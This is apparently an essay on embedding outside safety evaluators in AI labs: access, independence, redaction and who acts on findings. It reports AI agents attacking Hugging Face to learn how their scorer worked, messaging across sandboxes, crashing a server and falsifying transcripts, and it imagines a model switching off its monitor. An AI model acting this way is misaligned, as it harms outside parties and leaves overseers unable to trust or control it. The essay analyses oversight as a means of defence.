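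OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their exercises worked. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

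The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, at the end of July. They returned for two days in early August to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and for two more in the middle of the month, when OpenAI gave them a more complete set of records. On the last visit they learned that a word they thought referred to a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent. If they had published after the first visit, they would have repeated the mistake.

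The evaluators received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. To read every transcript in six days, each of the three evaluators would have had to read about 70 very long ones a day, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

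Charnock and colleagues report that the records were also missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, so they had few ways to check the files against other sources.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. Earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a recurrence were out of scope. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, and to some extent why, but they couldn't say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

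According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a fuller inquiry would involve finding out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted outsiders to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The Board has legal power to demand evidence, whereas METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation, though it described OpenAI as very forthcoming.

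### Whether staff speak candidly

A lab can order its engineers to attend an interview, but it can't guarantee that they will be candid. An engineer may answer every question truthfully and not mention that her team stopped reading one category of alarm in the spring, and the evaluator won't ask about it unless she already suspects it.

Charnock and colleagues expect that when evaluators are present, some employees may share concerns they haven't raised with management, while others may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. Evaluators can catch some omissions by comparing interviews with logs and documents. The next section covers the terms for staff interviews that labs and evaluators agreed on in autumn 2026.

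Dismissals can also affect candour. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The dismissals alone don't show that the company punished anyone for raising a concern. To judge that, an evaluator would need the company's reasons, the researchers' accounts and a way to check both. Colleagues rarely have all of this, and some may say less whatever the true reason was.

Research in hospitals shows how a lack of reported errors can be mistaken for safety. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error figures, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The more open units tended to have more recorded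 errors. Edmondson concluded that their staff were probably more willing to report mistakes, rather than more likely to make them.

Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The records will show 18 errors in the safer unit and 8 in the more dangerous one. Someone who compared two AI labs by the number of concerns their staff had raised could likewise mistake the more dangerous lab for the safer one.

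The study covered only eight units, too few to be conclusive, and nobody knew how many errors had gone unrecorded. It is still a good reason not to be reassured by a short list of complaints. An evaluator could ask what happened to the last few people who raised a concern, and whether anything changed as a result.

American aviation has a system designed to make people more willing to report safety problems. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish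 pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, even if the aviation agency learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

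An embedded evaluator could play a role like NASA's by hearing concerns in private and passing them on without names, but there are important differences. The aviation system mainly protects people from a regulator, while an employee at a lab has more to fear from her employer. Anonymity is also harder in a small team, where a description of the problem may be enough to identify the person who noticed it. (A later section discusses what whistleblower law can do about this.)

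Access to the lab's systems can help protect an employee who tells an evaluator about a problem. If an engineer says that a certain group of agents runs without monitoring, the evaluator can look for the gap in the logs and report what she finds there without mentioning the conversation.

### Which needs are prerequisites

Whether an arrangement is a prerequisite depends on what the evaluators are meant to conclude. They can do useful testing with only black-box access, which is enough to find some dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. But to conclude that a model lacks an ability, they need at least a version that won't refuse their requests.

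Verifying that a lab's monitoring works in practice requires access to the live system. Rein's pilot supports this, since he had to send traffic through Anthropic's actual monitors to learn which of his suspicions were right. A questionnaire is useful, but it can only establish what monitoring a lab claims to have.

The investigation at OpenAI shows that evaluators can learn a good deal from records alone. Without access to the live infrastructure, they established roughly how many agents took part and what most of them were trying to do. It is harder to say how much this added, because OpenAI was conducting its own investigation and might have reached the same conclusions. OpenAI's published report drew partly on the evaluators' work.

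More time improved that investigation but wasn't a prerequisite for it. Even the two days first planned would probably have produced some correct findings and at least one misunderstanding. A pre-launch evaluation needs a minimum amount of time, because evaluators who can't finish a single reliable test before the launch can't inform the decision. Three weeks will often be enough to run standard tests but not to design new ones.

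A liaison mostly saves time. Secure premises are essential only if the lab would otherwise refuse access or if remote access would be too dangerous. For example, a lab can email harmless test results but would be reckless to email its model weights.

The case for requiring candour from staff before external evaluation begins is strongest when evaluators judge how a company makes decisions. The minutes of a launch meeting may record that everyone agreed, and only someone who was there can tell evaluators that two people had objected beforehand and given up. Candour matters less when evaluators test attacks on a monitoring system, because they can see for themselves whether an attack worked.

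Neither embedded assessment can show what happens when staff hold back, because both companies invited the evaluators, and METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions at a busy time. Learning how much candour matters would require comparison with an assessment at a lab whose employees were afraid to talk, but from the outside such a lab might look like one with nothing to report.

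## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

An evaluator with full access to a lab's logs may still write a less critical report if the lab can replace her, cut her fee or edit what she publishes. Her independence depends on at least five things: who selects her, who pays her, what other business she has with the lab, who decides what she examines, and who controls publication. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. For example, a charity that refuses a lab's money may still need the lab's permission to publish.

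A lab that chooses its evaluators and controls which reports are published can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a serious flaw, and any evaluator who examines a flawed model has a two-thirds chance of catching it. If each model gets one evaluator who always publishes, 80 models receive clean reports, and 10 of those reports are wrong. Now suppose labs may hire up to three evaluators in turn, stop at the first clean report and suppress the others. A flawed model then gets a clean report unless all three evaluators catch the flaw, a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. About 91 models now receive clean reports, and 21 of those are wrong.

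The labs need both powers to do this. If all three evaluators examined every model and published their findings, the public would be better informed than with one evaluator, because all three would miss the same flaw only one time in 27 (assuming their mistakes are independent).

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such terms matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to send its pollution board a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client.

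Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board on 473 plants. A lottery left about half of the plants under the old system and moved the others to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
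- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures agreed with the engineers'.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings fell just below the limit.

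These figures imply that a clean report was almost no evidence that a plant complied. Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A reader should have put the chance of a violation at 59% before seeing a plant's report, and at 56% at best after seeing a clean one.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the terms of the work made the difference.

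Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with the new system. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. That makes sense if the owners of those plants expected the board to punish extreme violations, so the benefit of honest reports probably depended on a regulator who might act on them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers observed plants under only three of the 16 possible combinations (none of the changes, the first three, and all four). Random assignment alone may have been enough, because an auditor no longer had to please a client to be hired again. The repeated measurements alone may also have been enough, if auditors feared being caught. Or the old fees may have been too low to pay for real measurements, and the new fee covered them. Even the effect of the accuracy bonus is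 hard to isolate, because it began in the second year, when auditors had also had more time to learn that the engineers did come back to repeat measurements.

The experiment also cannot establish that independence is a prerequisite for auditing. Every plant in both groups had an auditor, so nobody measured what the old audits achieved compared with no audits. Their reports revealed so little that their benefits may well have been smaller than their cost.

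Labs could copy some of these changes more easily than others. A central fund could pay evaluators, and someone other than the lab could assign them, although random assignment works badly if only two or three organisations have the skills. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can retest a chimney within weeks for a modest sum, but a second team repeating a three-month investigation of a lab would need the same access and scarce experts as the first. Repeating a random sample of the individual tests would cost less.

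### The Boeing 737 MAX

Outside approval can also depend on people who work for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays these employees, and Boeing itself chose them when it developed the 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new control system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

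*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Transportation Committee, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents in this role had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

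The crashes had causes besides delegation. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who should have known about the change didn't. Regulators had delegated certification work for decades, partly because manufacturers' engineers know their planes best, and flying became much safer over that time. But if the FAA's own staff had seen the simulator result, they might have asked about it, with no career at Boeing to worry about.

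In response, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this work, and barred manufacturers from interfering with them. Congress let manufacturers keep paying these employees, perhaps because replacing so many specialists with government staff would have been slow and expensive.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. The first step he proposed was to place outside evaluators inside the labs, and he committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged the same day that his company would give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside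 assessment.

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports three conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, they should have no other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. The reported conditions cover payment only in part, and they don't cover who selects the evaluator, who sets the scope or who edits the report.

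Publication soon became the main dispute. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said the facts a lab most wants to protect may also be the ones that bear on a model's risk. For example, a lab's training methods may explain both why a model is so capable and why it deceives people. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on.

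### METR's place at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

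Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question of risk really requires them. The six evaluators are also kept separate from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six see.

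Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. Its contractual redaction right lets it have information removed before publication, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. This makes it harder for Anthropic to conceal that it has withheld something important.

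METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

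The tiers may be a sensible way to build trust with evaluators new to the work. But a reader who sees only a favourable report from the lowest tier can't tell whether Anthropic declined to release an unfavourable one. Anthropic could solve this by publishing a list of every review it commissions, with the date each one ended.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. An important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Anthropic picked METR, which has strong publication rights while the agreement lasts but no legal right to be inside the company.

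### Payment and other business

METR is paying for its work at Anthropic from its own funds. It says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have nonetheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Both claims can be true, since people can have friendships and shared beliefs without any payment between them.

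AI companies also give METR free use of their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab has some influence over METR because METR relies on this free use and the lab could end it. Control over access gives a lab influence in the same way, since a nonprofit evaluator can't do its work without access.

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more obvious problems. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The stated aim is to give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but a month later Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more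 limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool would resemble the central fund in Gujarat if someone other than the lab decided who received the money. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the agreement also allows Accenture to work for other developers and Anthropic to hire other evaluators. This makes the two companies less dependent on each other, but it also makes Accenture easier to replace.

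The two companies already had other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude so that Accenture could help its clients adopt it. On any ordinary reading, this is the significant commercial business that the researchers' letter says an evaluator shouldn't have. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially and operationally independent.

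Accenture stands to lose money if its clients come to distrust Claude. It also has a commercial partnership with OpenAI, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes as similar to its partnership with Anthropic. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less reliant on Anthropic, but also gives it a reason not to alarm clients about AI in general.

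Accenture can still be useful despite these conflicts. If a lab pays a consultant to find weaknesses in its safeguards, the consultant can find real ones, and the lab has good reason to want them found. The conflicts matter more when the same consultant tells the public that the safeguards are good enough.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi quotes long passages from the terms.

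Six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can use materials including relevant code, datasets, training records and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

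METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle to a second assessment that would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they had not settled its scope.

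Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's staff begin in early December and have six weeks. They can read transcripts, documents and the raw reasoning of a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refuses.

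Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. This looks more like supplying expertise than checking the company. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The other terms of Goodfire's work are vague. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), nobody has defined the "deep access" it will have.

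The table compares the agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Access | Close to a risk-assessment employee's | Agreed claims, models and periods | A few models; selected tests and documents | One large training run |
| Staff contact | Open, apart from excluded subjects | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
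| Payment | None; METR uses its own funds | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | None, under METR's general policy |
| Approval of personnel | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person | Unclear |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
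| If they disagree | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how limits affected its conclusions | Appeal to executives, then to a board committee | Unclear |

Transluce has the clearest route for complaints. Its staff first raise a disagreement with their contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, they can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including those on internal-only models that Transluce can't publish.

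That restriction is hard to justify as a general rule. OpenAI has good reason to hide the details of an unreleased model, but models can do harm during internal use, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If Transluce found that the tests worked well on released models but badly on a newer internal one, it could tell the board but not the public.

OpenAI's power to approve individual Transluce staff is less worrying, provided OpenAI uses it only to check for security problems and conflicts of interest. An evaluator shouldn't be able to bring in someone who is about to join a competitor. But OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic, and outsiders couldn't easily tell unless the evaluator published how many people OpenAI rejected and the reasons it gave.

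### What Apollo can do with a conversation

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, control over access and control over publication affect each other. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

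A rule like this has a reasonable purpose. An employee may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour about a colleague's project, and a published error could harm people who did nothing wrong. The rule barely restricts Apollo when it can confirm an engineer's statement in the logs, because it can then publish the finding without OpenAI's agreement.

If the relevant logs fall outside the agreed scope, however, Apollo has only the engineer's word and depends on OpenAI, the company under assessment, to confirm it. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees in much the same way. Broader access would therefore make the publication rule less restrictive without changing its wording.

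Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff is also restricted. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore can't safely use this route to report a problem without her managers knowing. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved, but the request itself could reveal who had something to report.

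### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Under METR's definition of employee-like access, quoted in Mother Jones, outside experts would ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". This is a fair standard, since no employee can see everything.

Assessors in OpenAI's first phase don't have the access an employee would. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that they can speak only to approved staff, a limit an employee would hardly expect. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although checking this is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company.

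The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made the same criticism. Mikita Balesni said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Both knew the work from the inside, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Mother Jones also has an interest, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The criticism holds without these sources, because readers can compare the published terms with the pledge.

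OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results affect release decisions.

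Anthropic agrees that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. This may explain why OpenAI gave different assessors different terms, but not why those terms fall short of a description that OpenAI's chief executive chose himself. Anthropic had no standard to follow either, yet it had given METR something close to that description a month earlier.

The companies differ less if one looks beyond METR. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI. Anthropic also has only one evaluator in its top tier. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations examine different parts of its safety work, and even a six-week project may find something useful. Critics can fairly object that OpenAI called the access employee-like and has yet to say when any assessor will have it.

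### How redaction works in practice

Labs had considerable control over publication before the autumn agreements. When METR reported on four companies' internal AI agents earlier in 2026, it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

Anthropic supplied internal data and interviews for METR's November report on how quickly the company's research is accelerating. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot." He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

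His second reason is serious. If METR had published the methods behind the speedup, other labs could have copied them, which might have increased the danger the report was about. But a lab can give the same reason for hiding something merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell which it is. They have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they will never see, so METR's independence matters more than it would if anyone could check the data.

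The report was separate from the embedded agreement, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction right under that agreement. In future disputes, a third party could help. For example, an arbitrator bound by confidentiality could read the disputed passage and publish only a ruling on whether it fell into an agreed category.

### The AEF-1 standard

OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation has no settled standard, but there is a standard for independent evaluation more generally. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, publishes AEF-1, which covers minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

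METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the most access. OpenAI's agreements may still give each team enough to answer its own question, which is what a minimum standard can reasonably require. A team that studies one training run doesn't need every document in the company, but it must say clearly that its conclusions cover only that run.

The evaluators' independence varies more. METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, but Accenture is paid and also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's models. The lab chose the evaluator in every case. An evaluator that the lab doesn't pay can still refuse bad terms without losing income. This may be one reason METR got better publication rights than SecureBio, though METR's experience and reputation could explain that equally well.

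Transparency is the easiest of the three for a lab to provide, because describing the terms takes little work and reveals few secrets. Apollo and Transluce have both published a good deal about their terms. Transluce's promise to list refused requests is especially useful, because readers can then judge whether "we found no serious problem" came from a thorough search or one that OpenAI had cut short.

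A standard can't make every evaluation equally independent, and that probably shouldn't be its goal. David Rein found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring during METR's March pilot, although Anthropic had invited him and the public saw only part of his report. Anthropic could fix those flaws regardless of who chose the evaluator. Independence matters more when outsiders use a report to decide whether to trust a lab, since they can't repeat the work. The pollution board in Gujarat had to rely on reports in the same way, and for years the ones it received contained almost no useful information.

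## Who can act on a finding

During its pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a bug that let some AI agents work without monitoring, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a problem. Nobody needed one in this case, because the fix was quick and there was no apparent reason to oppose it.

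A finding is harder to act on if it would delay a launch by two months. Employees who have promised the product to customers will ask whether the test was realistic, sometimes with good reason. The evaluator can't settle that argument, so somebody at the lab has to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out what outside assessors need in order to do good work, but doesn't require developers to act on the results.

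### From the evaluator to the release decision

Suppose an evaluator reports, three weeks before launch, that a new model doing ordinary coding work sometimes switches off the software that monitors it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. Without such a person, a finding may never leave the team whose work is in question. Even with one, that person may play the finding down or lack the authority to insist on an expensive remedy.

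OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. According to an update from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, a team noticed in May that agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing within days. These events look more alarming in hindsight, but if OpenAI had required staff to suspend any test in which isolated agents made contact, they would not have needed to work out what the contact meant before stopping the test.

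A lab can set a threshold before testing for when it will hold a launch. For example, it might decide to hold the launch if the model disables its monitor in more than one run in 1,000. If staff choose the limit after seeing three such runs, they already know which limit would keep the launch on schedule.

Strict thresholds stop safe models too. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of the alarms will be false. A lab therefore has good reason not to cancel a launch automatically when a model crosses the threshold. It can instead put the launch on hold and let somebody outside the product team lift the hold after writing down the reasons.

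The lab also has to decide in advance what it will do once a model crosses the line. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, names a "critical" level of capability but leaves the safeguards for that level to a later update. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cyberattacks before it had made the update, so staff had to devise the safeguards as they went along. (The next section covers Astra's limited release.)

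Each step needs a deadline, and together the steps have to fit in the time before launch. A finding reported three weeks before the launch leaves 15 working days. If the owner has 5 days to respond, the lab's safety group has 5 and a board committee has 10, the committee will answer a week after the launch. Shorter deadlines help, but what happens if nobody decides in time matters more. If the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, every delay favours the launch. Requiring approval gives the product team a reason to answer questions quickly.

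Commercial staff must also be unable to overrule the person who decides. The head of sales can argue for the launch, and perhaps appeal to the board, but can't proceed in the meantime. The chief executive is a harder case because he or she is responsible for both safety and revenue. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. They don't define "serious" or "unresolved". Unless the lab does so, it could call a dispute resolved because its own managers had reached a decision.

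Finally, somebody has to check that the remedy works. After an evaluation ends, the evaluator may not learn until the next visit whether the lab acted on the finding. The lab could agree to a retest on a fixed date and delay the launch until the model passes.

A lab doesn't need all of this before it invites its first evaluator. For problems that are easy to fix, it needs little more than someone to receive the report. Binding authority matters for findings that are hard to act on, which probably include most of those that could prevent a disaster.

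### What internal audit adds

A board that has the final say still depends on executives for most of its information. Many large companies deal with this through internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's own risk management works and reports directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains where this team fits in the widely used Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in risk or compliance who support and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in the operations it examines.

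Safety testers try to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and external evaluators may investigate the same question with their own methods. An internal auditor would check how the lab chose its tests, whether the results reached the person who approved the launch, and whether a fix promised in March existed by June. The auditor is on staff and can follow a problem for years, but depends on the company for a salary.

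Schuett found no public sign that any frontier lab had an internal audit team. He proposed that labs create one to look for weak evaluations and check whether staff follow the safety framework. The team would attend meetings, interview people and read documents. Employees could also take concerns to it. If an engineer saw early signs of dangerous behaviour and a research lead threatened to fire her for speaking up, the team could tell the board without making sensitive details public.

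Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it's hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. It might have given the directors better evidence, but it couldn't have helped them withstand the staff revolt that followed.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls) and of governance. Governance audits cost least and stay valid longest, but can miss technical failures. For example, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017, but it left a known software flaw unpatched and hackers exploited it.

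They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs, to keep the most sensitive material inside the company. The usual yearly cycle suits governance, but they cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a year-old audit would be three releases out of date. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the time between releases.

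Schuett gives three limits of internal audit. It slows decisions, and researchers may resent it. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, so he regards external auditors as an important complement. The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. In other industries, studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have it. Nobody has measured its effect at a frontier lab.

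Internal audit also doesn't give anyone new authority to stop a launch. Better information makes that authority more useful if the board already has it, but otherwise the auditors may only document the problem more thoroughly.

### Texas City and Silicon Valley Bank

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A federal agency investigated the accident itself, while a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined management and safety culture at BP's five American refineries. The panel's 2007 report is usually called the Baker Panel report.

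BP's audits and inspections had identified plenty of hazards, but the panel concluded that the company had sometimes failed to deal with them promptly or track them until they were fixed. The same problems turned up in later audits. Auditors had focused much more on whether BP had the management systems the law required than on whether those systems made the refineries safer. Managers had also taken comfort from falling personal injury rates, which are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

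After 15 people died, the panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor to check that the remedies were carried out and to report on progress every year for at least five years.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own conduct the following month. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness, roughly three times the average for similar banks.

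Unlike METR or BP's auditors, the Federal Reserve had legal power to force changes. In 2021, its staff found serious weaknesses in how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. They began preparing an enforcement action in 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank failed. The review attributed the delay partly to supervisors' habit of continuing to gather evidence and seek consensus. The supervisors had no deadline for using their power.

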